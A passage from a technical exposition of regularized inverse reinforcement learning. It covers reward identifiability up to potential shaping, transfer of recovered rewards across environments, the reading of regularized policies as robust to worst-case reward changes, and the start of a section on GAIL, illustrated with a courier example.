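Strict convexity gives a unique optimum but no limit on how far that optimum moves when the reward changes slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one by proving strong convexity. Suppose Ω is strongly convex with constant η_Ω, with distances measured by the sum of absolute differences, and every policy gives every state a weight of at least ν_min > 0. Then Ω̄ is strongly convex on 𝒟 with constant

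η = η_Ω · ν_min · (1−γ)²

The first factor, η_Ω, is the curvature of the policy regularizer. It equals λ for Shannon entropy, and the value used for Tsallis entropy with index 1/2 and n actions is λ/(2n). The factor ν_min appears because a difference between two policies in a state affects Ω̄ only in proportion to how often the agent visits that state. The last factor converts differences between policies into differences between visitation distributions. A small change in policy can alter the agent's path for many later steps, so the distance between two visitation distributions can be up to 1/(1−γ) times the largest distance between the policies in any state. This factor is squared because strong convexity is defined in terms of squared distances.

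If two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, the absolute differences between their optimal visitation distributions sum to at most ε/η. This guarantee can be very weak. The original courier has ν_min = 0, because she can avoid the second stop. If one trip in ten began there, ν_min would be 0.01 and η would be 0.0001 at λ = 1. A reward change of 0.01 would then give a bound of 100, although the sum can never exceed 2. A direct calculation for this process gives a constant of at least 3 in place of η, which lowers the bound to 0.0033. The general formula gives a looser bound because it has to cover the worst process with the same γ and ν_min.

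The 2024 paper also proves that if the regularizer is steep and ν_min is positive, the shortfall of any d under a reward r equals the Bregman divergence of d from the optimal distribution for r. In that case, r and the gradient reward of the optimal policy for r differ only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Steepness is necessary here. Under the sparsemax at λ = 1, the courier's best policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0), and her old mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) falls 0.09 short of the best return. The Bregman divergence between the two policies is only 0.03. She takes road C on 20% of trips, and the gradient reward overstates its value by 0.30, which accounts for the other 0.06.

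### Penalizing the visits themselves

The supporting-plane argument works for any differentiable convex penalty F, even one that doesn't come from a policy regularizer. If an agent maximizes ⟨r, d⟩ − F(d), then the reward ∇F(d_E) makes the expert optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) cover this general case. The choice of F determines which reward an observer recovers.

In the average-reward setting, Neu and colleagues compare the negative conditional entropy, which is the Shannon version of Ω̄, with the negative entropy of d itself, Σ d(s,a) ln d(s,a). The entropy of d equals the entropy of the state weights plus the average entropy of the policy, so the second regularizer also rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states. For the courier's mix, the entropy of d is 0.549, of which only 0.103 comes from her choice of road.

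The two penalties also lead to different computations. Neu and colleagues measure each penalty relative to a reference. The penalty on the policy then gives a softmax within each state, and the values satisfy a regularized Bellman equation. The penalty on d gives a single softmax over all state-action pairs, and finding the values requires minimizing one function that involves every state. An earlier algorithm, Relative Entropy Policy Search, uses the penalty on d.

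To learn a policy from recorded data alone, Nachum and Dai penalize an f-divergence between d and the data distribution d_D, F(d) = Σ d_D(s,a) f(d(s,a)/d_D(s,a)). For a given policy, the dual of their problem has no constraints, and its expectations use only starting states and recorded transitions. But the dual contains a convex function of an average over next states. Since the data usually include only one next state for each recorded action, substituting that sample for the average biases the result.

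The gradient of this penalty is f′(d/d_D), so the recoverable reward depends on the ratio of the expert's visits to those in the data. The reward is the ratio itself, d_E/d_D, when f(x) = x²/2, and its logarithm plus a constant when f(x) = x ln x. The table gives the rewards for the courier's mix with a weight of 1 on each penalty, leaving out constants that apply to every entry. The dataset comes from a courier who picks roads uniformly.

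| | Expert's visits | Policy entropy: ln π_E | Entropy of d: ln d_E | KL from data: ln(d_E/d_D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 0.050 | −0.69 | −3.00 | 0.41 |
| Road B | 0.030 | −1.20 | −3.51 | −0.11 |
| Road C | 0.020 | −1.61 | −3.91 | −0.51 |
| Second stop | 0.027 | 0 | −3.61 | −0.11 |
| After the trip | 0.873 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The gaps between the roads are the same under the first two penalties, since ln d_E is ln π_E plus the logarithm of the state's weight, but the rewards differ between states. With a penalty on the policy, an observer can compute the reward in a state from the expert's choices there. With a penalty on d, the observer also needs to know how often the expert reaches that state, which also depends on the starting distribution, the transitions and the discount factor.

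Each reward reproduces the expert only with its own penalty. An agent with the policy penalty and the reward ln d_E would take road B on 1.8% of trips instead of 30%, because it would get the low reward at the second stop and no bonus for visiting a rare state. An agent with the entropy penalty on d and the reward ln π_E would take road B on about 80% of trips.

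## Which other rewards fit the policy, and whether they transfer

Jeon and colleagues proved that the gradient reward t and every shaped version of it make an expert's policy optimal, but they left open whether any other rewards do too. The answer depends on whether the expert's policy gives every available action a positive probability. The question matters because two rewards that produce the same policy in one environment can produce different policies in another.

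### The complete set of valid rewards

Suppose that Ω is differentiable and that π is optimal under some reward r and gives every action positive probability. Then t is the optimal advantage function for r, so the action values r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] equal t(s,a;π) + v(s), where v is the optimal regularized value. Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = t(s,a;π) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

This is t plus potential shaping with the potential −v. Conversely, any choice of v gives a valid reward, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So the valid rewards are exactly the shaped versions of t, with one free number per state.

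For the courier at λ = 1 under Shannon entropy, t is (−0.80, −1.00, −1.70) at the depot and zero elsewhere. Her true reward corresponds to v = 1.80 at the depot, 0.5 at the second stop and 0 after the trip. The reward for road B, for example, is −1.00 + 1.80 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. An observer who sees only her choices cannot find the three values of v.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the result for Shannon entropy, where t is λ ln π, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They showed that for every policy with positive probabilities and every function v, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with v as the optimal value. They assume the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy gives only n(k−1) independent numbers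 because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining n unknowns are the values v(s).

### Actions the expert never takes

If the expert never takes some action, the optimality condition for that action becomes an inequality. Moving a little probability to the action must not improve the objective, which only requires its value to be low enough:

r(s,a) ≤ t(s,a;π) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] whenever π(a|s) = 0

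The rewards of the actions the policy uses still satisfy the equality. Under the sparsemax at λ = 1, the courier never takes road C, whose gradient reward is −0.76. If v is zero everywhere, any reward for road C up to −0.76 fits the policy. Her true action value for road C, shifted in the same way, is −1.06, so it also fits, but no shaping of t produces it.

In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave the complete set of rewards that fit a policy for any convex penalty on the visitation distribution. They contrast two penalties in a problem with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With Shannon entropy, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time, which implies that the rewards differ by exactly 2. With half the sum of squared probabilities as the penalty, the expert always takes the better action, which implies only that the rewards differ by at least 1.

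A steep regularizer rules out this extra freedom because it makes every optimal policy use every action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that steep regularizers therefore identify the reward up to potential shaping, provided no other constraint is active. A regularizer that isn't steep does the same whenever the expert uses every action, as the courier does under the sparsemax once λ exceeds 1.6.

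Limits on behaviour create a similar ambiguity. In the earlier example, the expert has rewards 0 and 2 and a Shannon entropy penalty, but may take the better action at most 75% of the time. The resulting policy fits any reward difference of at least ln 3, or about 1.10. An observer who doesn't know about the limit would conclude that the difference is exactly ln 3. If someone lifted the limit, the observer would still predict 75%, but the expert would move to 88%. In general, the observer can add to the reward any non-negative multiple of the cost that an active limit bounds, and the reward will still fit the policy.

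### Why t cannot predict a change in behaviour

Under t, an agent's regularized return is minus the discounted sum of its Bregman divergences from the expert's policy in the states it visits. Every divergence is non-negative and is zero when the agent copies the expert, so the expert's policy is optimal under t whatever the transition probabilities, starting distribution or discount factor. An agent trained on t in a new environment will therefore repeat the expert's old choices, even where the expert would choose differently there.

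Suppose the second stop moves from the end of road B to the end of road C. The roads are now worth 1, 0.35 and 0.55, so the courier would take them 46%, 24% and 30% of the time. An agent with reward t would still take them 45%, 37% and 18% of the time. Under the courier's true reward, the agent's objective is 0.053 below the best possible.

The formula for valid rewards also shows what is missing. Let P be the old transition probabilities and P′ the new ones. Under P′, a valid reward r with values v leads to the same policy as the reward

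t(s,a;π) + γ ( E_P′[v(s′)] − E_P[v(s′)] )

because the rest of r is potential shaping under P′. The bracket is the change in the expected value of where the action leads. For the courier it is −0.5 on road B and +0.5 on road C. Choosing t amounts to setting v to zero, which makes the bracket vanish for every change. Other wrong choices of v give a correction, but the wrong one.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π an "entangled" reward for this reason. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, with Shannon entropy and fixed transitions and discounting, all valid rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies. Log π is therefore enough for comparing policies in the expert's own environment.

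Predicting behaviour elsewhere requires much more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) ask when every reward that fits the expert also gives the right policy under all small changes to the transition probabilities and all changes to the limits on behaviour. For steep, strictly convex penalties, this happens only if the observer has identified the reward up to a single constant. Observing one expert in one environment is never enough for this if there is more than one state and the reward can be any table, so the observer needs further information that determines v.

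### Rewards that depend only on the state

One option is to assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. An expert then prefers one action to another only because of where it leads. Under Shannon entropy, the formula for valid rewards becomes

λ ln( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ ( E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b] )

The relative frequencies of two actions therefore determine the difference in value between their destinations. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when some v satisfies these equations for every state and pair of actions. When there are many actions, most policies fail this test because there are far more equations than unknowns. The courier's policy also fails. Roads A and C both end her trip, so under a state-only reward she would take them equally often, but she takes A on 45% of trips and C on 18%.

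If a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant provided that the only functions of the state whose expected next value is, in every state, the same for all actions are the constant functions. Fu and colleagues had stated a simpler condition. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require chains of links to connect all states. Cao and colleagues point out that this isn't sufficient. If an agent has only one action, with a random outcome, such chains may connect all its states, but watching it reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that Fu and colleagues' condition is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcomes equals the number of possible next states.

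Fu and colleagues tested the idea with AIRL, their adversarial algorithm, in random processes with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. AIRL recovered this reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage function when it could also depend on the action. After the transition probabilities changed, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the other reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

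They then trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, shrank and disabled two of its legs, and retrained it using the recovered reward. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its two remaining legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. An ant that copied the original policy didn't move forwards at all and scored −58.8. In a second task, they moved the walls of a maze between training and testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, because the other rewards favoured the old path, now blocked.

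Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert. The loss was small on two of the other three benchmark tasks.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually allow the reward to depend on the action but assume that they know it for one action in each state. Let a₀ be that action and g(s) its reward. Applying the formula for valid rewards to a₀ and rearranging gives

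v(s) = g(s) − t(s,a₀;π) + γ E[v(s′)|s,a₀]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes a₀ and receives g − t, so it has exactly one solution. Once v is known, the formula gives the reward of every other action. The reference action is often to do nothing or to choose an outside option. John Rust's model of engine replacement used this approach, with the known reward set to zero.

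Suppose an observer of the courier knows that road C has a reward of 0.1, the second stop has a reward of 0.5, and there is no reward after the trip. The equation then gives the true values 1.80, 0.5 and 0, and the observer recovers the whole reward. If the observer sets the second stop's reward to zero for convenience, the recovered reward of road B is 0.8. This fits the courier's choices equally well, but it predicts no change in her behaviour when the stop moves to road C. A normalization always selects a single reward, but that reward is the true one only if the assumed rewards are right.

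*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method, for Shannon entropy, to cases where the average reward in each state is known under some chosen distribution over actions. This helps when no single action has a known reward. In medicine, records of patients' outcomes under standard care might supply the average. To estimate the reward, one fits the expert's policy and then solves a linear Bellman equation. In the paper's experiments, this recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that depends on seeing the reference action often. According to the paper, any policy with positive probabilities can be explained by some reward in this model, so finding one doesn't show that the expert behaves as the model assumes.

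### Experts in different environments

An observer can also learn about v by watching experts who share a reward but act in different environments. In the courier's original town, the log of the ratio of her use of road B to her use of road C is 0.7. In a town where the second stop is on road C instead, it is −0.2. Moving the stop takes its discounted value away from B and adds it to C, so the log ratio falls by twice that discounted value. The drop is 0.9, so the discounted value is 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stop is therefore worth 0.5 more than ending the trip.

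In general, each expert gives one expression for the common reward, with its own unknown values. Setting the two equal gives

t₁(s,a) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = t₂(s,a) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

for every state and action. These are linear equations in 2n unknowns, where n is the number of states. They can't determine everything, because adding a constant to the reward changes no one's behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved for Shannon entropy that the experts identify the reward up to a constant if this is the only remaining freedom. They stated their condition in terms of all pairs of functions v₁ and v₂, which makes it hard to check directly.

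Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test of a matrix's rank. The matrix is a stack of blocks, one for each action. Each block has I − γ₁T₁ on the left and I − γ₂T₂ on the right, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ contain the two experts' transition probabilities for that action. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For three experts, a similar matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

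The courier's two towns fail this test, with a rank of 4 instead of 5, even though they reveal the value of the stop. No road in either town leads back to the depot, so a bonus for being there would never affect her choices. It would affect them only in a new town with a road back to the depot.

The experts can also differ only in their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that two such experts in the same environment identify the reward if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next state is the same under every action. This is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert.

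A deadline can have a similar effect with a single expert. Cao and colleagues consider an expert whose reward stays the same over time but whose task ends after a fixed number of steps, with a known final reward. The expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches because less of the future remains, and this change helps separate immediate from later rewards. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the expert can reach every state at the last decision step and different action sequences distribute time among the states in enough independent ways.

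Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables. A reward for sunshine adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it never affects a choice. For the same reason, failing to identify it does no harm in a new environment where the agent still can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition under which a reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if the observer hasn't fully identified the true reward.

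Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features reduces the number of unknowns, so one expert can be enough to identify it. The 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proves that one expert identifies such a reward exactly if no non-zero combination of the features equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix, as in the test for two experts.

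### How different the environments must be

The rank test assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. In practice, the observer estimates these policies from demonstrations, and a reward that fits almost perfectly can be badly wrong.

In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed this with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Since the experts' actions have almost no effect on the next state, both experts choose almost at random. The opposite reward, −1 in state 1, therefore fits the first expert exactly and the second almost exactly. Yet the pair passes the rank test for every positive β.

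Now put an agent with the opposite reward in an environment where it can stay in state 0 or move permanently to state 1. It moves only 4% of the time, and its return under the true reward is 4.81 below the best possible 16.20. (The paper's main text misprints the new environment's transition rule, which as printed would give a loss of about 1.1.)

The geometry of the valid rewards explains the failure. Each expert restricts the reward to a flat set, which consists of the true reward plus any shaping term for that environment. Two experts restrict it to the intersection of their sets. A small error in each set moves the intersection only a little if the sets cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are almost parallel.

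Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines or planes to sets of higher dimension. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both sets contain the constant shifts. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when the environments pass the rank test, and in the example it shrinks in proportion to β. Suppose that each expert falls at most ε̂ short of the best return under the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent trained on that reward in any other environment then loses at most

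ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

under the true reward. Here η is the strong convexity constant of the penalty on visits, and σ measures how strongly differences in reward show up in behaviour. The theorem requires a steep regularizer and a minimum weight on every state. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

For Shannon entropy, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1−γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 485 million when R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. For Tsallis entropy with index 1/2, the bound grows only polynomially in R/λ and 1/(1−γ). These are worst-case guarantees, and the paper leaves open whether they can be tightened.

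A reward recovered from a single expert also transfers approximately to sufficiently similar environments. In this case, the relevant principal angle is the largest one, and it should be small. This does not contradict the 2023 result, which required the policy to be exactly right.

To test the theory, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour simulated two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. A stronger wind made the environments differ more and increased θ₂. As the wind got stronger, the recovered reward was closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the four movement actions rearranged.

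### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while the environment may be easy to change. For example, a robotics laboratory needs a skilled operator for each demonstration but can easily change an object's weight. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the expert next. They assume Shannon entropy with a known temperature, a fixed number of steps per demonstration, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

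The method measures how informative an environment is by the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward's weights. If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change of the weights in that direction would noticeably alter the expert's policy, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along it. Shaping directions have zero curvature, so no amount of data from that environment helps estimate the weights along them. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would add the most information to what it already has.

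After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may have an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from directions that none of the observed environments reveals.

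Villin and colleagues compared methods on random processes with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had ten environments available and saw 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly diverse" sets, every pair of environments differed strongly, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

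| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method (environment design) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying one policy from many environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learning a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

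Actively choosing environments helped most when they were unevenly diverse, because cycling through them then wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. Learning a reward from a single environment did worse than copying the policy. A reward transfers better than a policy only if the data determine the parts of the reward that matter in other environments.

The learner that chose actively from the start did best in both cases, although the theoretical guarantee requires the cycling phase. It also did best in a second experiment with 100 random mazes, where the expert received a reward for reaching and waiting at one of three goals. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100.

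The active learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave much of the maze open, the expert wanders uniformly at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

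## Reading the regularizer as a worst-case change of reward

A regularized agent chooses the same policy as an unregularized agent who expects an opponent to see her policy and then change the rewards to hurt her as much as possible. The regularizer determines which changes the opponent may make. The most damaging change against a policy π is −t(·;π), where t is the same function that recovers a reward from a policy.

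### The equivalence and its proof

Take one state with action values q. The opponent adds x(a) to the reward of each action a and may choose any x with Ω*(−x) ≤ 0. For every policy π,

⟨π, q⟩ − Ω(π) = min over x with Ω*(−x) ≤ 0 of ⟨π, q + x⟩

The proof uses the Fenchel-Young inequality and two properties of the gradient reward, Ω*(t) = 0 and ⟨π, t⟩ = Ω(π):

1. ⟨π, −x⟩ ≤ Ω(π) + Ω*(−x) ≤ Ω(π), so no change open to the opponent costs the agent more than Ω(π).
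2. The opponent may choose x = −t(·;π), because Ω*(t) = 0.
3. That choice costs the agent ⟨π, t⟩ = Ω(π), the most possible.

If the regularizer is steep and π gives some action zero probability, t isn't finite, and the opponent can get arbitrarily close to the minimum but can't reach it.

The result extends to a whole process if the opponent chooses its change separately in each state. The right-hand side is then the one-step update for an agent facing the opponent, which equals the regularized Bellman operator T_π,Ω. The two updates therefore have the same fixed point, so the regularized value of any policy is its ordinary value under the worst rewards in the set.

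### Why the used actions end up equal

The table shows the opponent's best change against three of the courier's policies at λ = 1. The Tsallis regularizer has q = 2 and k = 1/2.

| Regularizer | Policy at the depot | Worst-case change | Road values after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | (0.449, 0.368, 0.183), optimal | (0.80, 1.00, 1.70) | (1.80, 1.80, 1.80) |
| Shannon | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), her old mix | (0.69, 1.20, 1.61) | (1.69, 2.00, 1.71) |
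| Tsallis | (0.6, 0.4, 0), optimal | (0.16, 0.36, 0.76) | (1.16, 1.16, 0.86) |

All these changes are increases. Under these regularizers the opponent has to add some reward, and it adds the most on the roads that the courier seldom takes.

Under her old mix, road B is worth more than the other two after the change, so she gains by moving a little probability to it. The opponent can adjust its reply, but its previous reply was already the best one, so after a small move the adjustment takes away much less than she gains. She has no such gain left only when all the roads she uses are worth the same. This is the optimality condition from before, and the common value is Ω*(q).

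Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived the game for a single decision with a KL penalty. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so each is indifferent among the actions it uses. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the game to sequences of decisions and used it to check trained policies. In a small grid world with a reward of 5 for one object and −1 for stepping in water, they confirmed that the changed values were equal across actions in every cell.

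The Tsallis agent never takes road C, so the opponent could raise road C's reward by more than 0.76 without affecting her return. An increase of 1.06 would make all three roads worth 1.16. Because she never takes road C, an observer also can't recover its true value.

### Which rewards the set contains

For any x in the set, the agent's return under the changed reward is at least her regularized objective. How useful this guarantee is depends on what the set contains.

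Applying the constraint to the policy that always takes action a gives x(a) ≥ −Ω(always a), so the opponent can't cut an action's reward by more than the penalty for always taking that action. For negative Shannon and Tsallis entropy, this penalty is zero, so the opponent can't cut any action's reward. Brekelmans and colleagues prove this for Tsallis indices up to 1, but the argument here holds for every positive index.

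The original reward, x = 0, belongs to the set only if Ω is never negative. Negative entropy does not meet this condition, so the Shannon agent's guarantee of 1.80 does not apply to the original reward, under which the agent averages 0.76.

With the KL divergence from a uniform reference, the courier's policy is the same, but the opponent's best change becomes (−0.30, −0.10, 0.60), after which every road is worth 0.70. The two sets are

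Shannon: Σₐ exp(−x(a)/λ) ≤ 1
KL: Σₐ p_ref(a) exp(−x(a)/λ) ≤ 1

Doubling λ doubles every x in either set. The KL set grows because it is convex and contains zero. The Shannon set shrinks because the increases that the opponent has to make also double. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, used the Shannon set and concluded that stronger regularization may make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues concluded the opposite using the KL set. Both sets describe the same policies, so an observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour which set it is guarding against.

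Even the KL set leaves out some ordinary risks. Suppose roadworks reduce only the reward of road B, by 0.3. The average of exp(−x) is then 1.12, so this change lies outside the set at λ = 1, and the courier's return falls to 0.65, below the guaranteed 0.70. No other temperature would bring the change into the set, because the opponent must always raise some reward to lower another. Ω and λ determine the set, and people often choose them for exploration or stability, not from an estimate of how the rewards might be wrong.

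### How the published versions differ

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) covers convex penalties on the visitation distribution. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives the regularizer from a set of rewards. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men et al., 2023) extends that work to learning algorithms. The statement proved above is the Fenchel-robust theorem from *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman et al., 2025).

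| Version | Reward changes covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine | Σₐ exp(−x(a)/λ) ≤ 1 in each state | Shannon entropy |
| Husain and colleagues | Any x, but the opponent pays Ω̄*(−x) | Convex penalty on visits; equivalence at the optimum |
| Brekelmans and colleagues | Ω*(−x) ≤ 0 | Mainly KL and α-divergences from a reference policy |
| Derman and colleagues | Any closed, convex, bounded set chosen in advance | A separate set for each state |
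| Jiralerspong and colleagues | Ω*(−x) ≤ 0 in each state | Any convex policy regularizer; holds for every policy |

The α-divergences are a family that includes KL divergence and, with a uniform reference, matches Tsallis entropy up to scale and a constant.

Derman and colleagues also construct sets for the standard regularizers, but these sets depend on the policy. For Shannon entropy at λ = 1, x(a) must be at least −ln π(a). For Tsallis entropy, the lower limit is (1 − π(a))/2. For the courier's Tsallis policy, the worst-case change is then (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), compared with (0.16, 0.36, 0.76) for −t. Both average 0.24 under her policy, but after the first change, roads A and B are worth 1.20 and 1.10, so she isn't indifferent between them. A set that changes with the policy is also hard to interpret as uncertainty about the environment. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because its set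 is the same for every policy.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of rewards, a worst-case optimal policy π* is also optimal for some single reward with Shannon entropy regularization. That reward is log π*, the gradient reward at λ = 1, so finding it requires solving the worst-case problem first.

### Generating sequences with an imperfect reward

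Jiralerspong and colleagues apply the theorem to programs that build proteins or DNA one piece at a time. A model trained on laboratory data scores each finished sequence, but the score may differ from the property researchers want. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a common method for this task, sample sequences with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. When there is only one way to build each sequence, sampling this way is the same as Shannon regularization.

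The forced increases in the Shannon set add up over many steps. With 20 amino acids to choose from and λ = 1, an opponent that raises the reward of every option equally must add at least ln 20, or about 3.0, at each step. For a protein of 237 amino acids, the total is about 710, so the agent is guarding against rewards very far from the score it received. A related problem is that the policy can give a huge number of mediocre sequences more total probability than a few excellent ones.

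Their alternative mixes two penalties:

Ω(π) = λ [ w KL(π, d) − (1 − w) H(π) ]

Here H is Shannon entropy, w lies between 0 and 1, and d is a softmax of the agent's current action values. For a fixed d, the set is Σₐ d(a)^w exp(−x(a)/λ) ≤ 1. The paper prints an extra factor of 1/ω in front of the sum, which doesn't follow from the conjugate it gives. The set contains the original reward at w = 1. For smaller w it generally doesn't, though it can contain cuts to some rewards.

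On the largest task, designing fluorescent proteins, the best sufficiently distinct sequences had an average score over 15 runs of 2.95 for w = 0.25, 2.44 for w = 0, 2.05 for w = 1 and 1.90 for a GFlowNet. These results show that the new method finds high-scoring sequences, but they don't measure robustness, because the scores come from the same model that supplied the reward in training. The theorem also assumes a fixed regularizer, whereas d changes with the action values.

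### Choosing the uncertainty first

Derman and colleagues begin with a set ℛ of plausible reward changes and compute the regularizer from it:

Ω(π) = max over x in ℛ of −⟨π, x⟩

If ℛ contains every x with Euclidean length at most ρ, then Ω(π) = ρ‖π‖. For the courier with ρ = 1, the best policy is (0.571, 0.429, 0). The worst-case change is (−0.8, −0.6, 0), which leaves the roads worth 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This ℛ includes the change caused by the roadworks on road B. Someone who expects smaller changes can reduce ρ.

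Changes in the transition probabilities need something more, because the harm from ending up in a different state depends on that state's value. Let the opponent also change the table of transition probabilities out of each state by a Euclidean length of at most ρ_P. The penalty becomes

‖π‖ ( ρ + γ ρ_P ‖v‖ )

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of state values. Derman and colleagues call a process with this penalty on both policy and values a twice-regularized MDP, or R² MDP. The penalty changes whenever v does, so the theory for a fixed Ω no longer applies directly. For example, adding a constant to every reward changes ‖v‖ and can therefore change the optimal policy.

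Derman and colleagues keep the Bellman operators contracting by requiring ρ_P to be below (1−γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. With the courier's three states and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.064. A second limit ensures that higher next-state values never lower the update. They leave its interpretation open, but it equals the smallest transition probability from the state to any state, including itself. If any transition is impossible, as in the courier's trip, this limit is zero and the theorem allows no transition uncertainty. The method also allows changed tables that don't contain valid probabilities, which makes it more cautious than necessary.

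The main practical benefit is speed. On a 5-by-5 grid, ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds, the twice-regularized method took 0.03 seconds, and a method that solved the opponent's problem numerically at every update took 118.6 seconds.

Derman and colleagues also trained neural networks on three simulated control tasks and then changed physical properties such as gravity. The twice-regularized networks did about as well as those trained with the numerical method, and both usually did better than ordinary networks. But these tests bounded the changes separately for each action, with the same limits everywhere, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step. In these tasks the total reward depends only on how long an episode lasts, so a small constant deduction doesn't change which policy is optimal. The better results probably come from differences in how the networks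 learned.

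## Adversarial training of rewards for any regularizer

Computing the gradient reward t(s,a;π_E) requires the expert's action probabilities, but an observer usually has only recordings of what the expert did. Adversarial methods work from these recordings. They train a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner changes its policy to make the pairs harder to tell apart. Generative adversarial networks use the same scheme.

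### GAIL: a classifier as the training signal

GAIL, the algorithm in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trains a classifier to output D(s,a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner's reward is −log D(s,a), which is higher when the pair looks more like the expert's.

For a fixed learner, the best classifier is D = d_π/(d_π + d_E). With this classifier, the learner's objective is to minimize

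JS(d_π, d_E) − λH(π)

where H is causal entropy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS is the KL divergence of d_π from the average of the two distributions, plus that of d_E from the same average. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, still describes GAIL by this objective.

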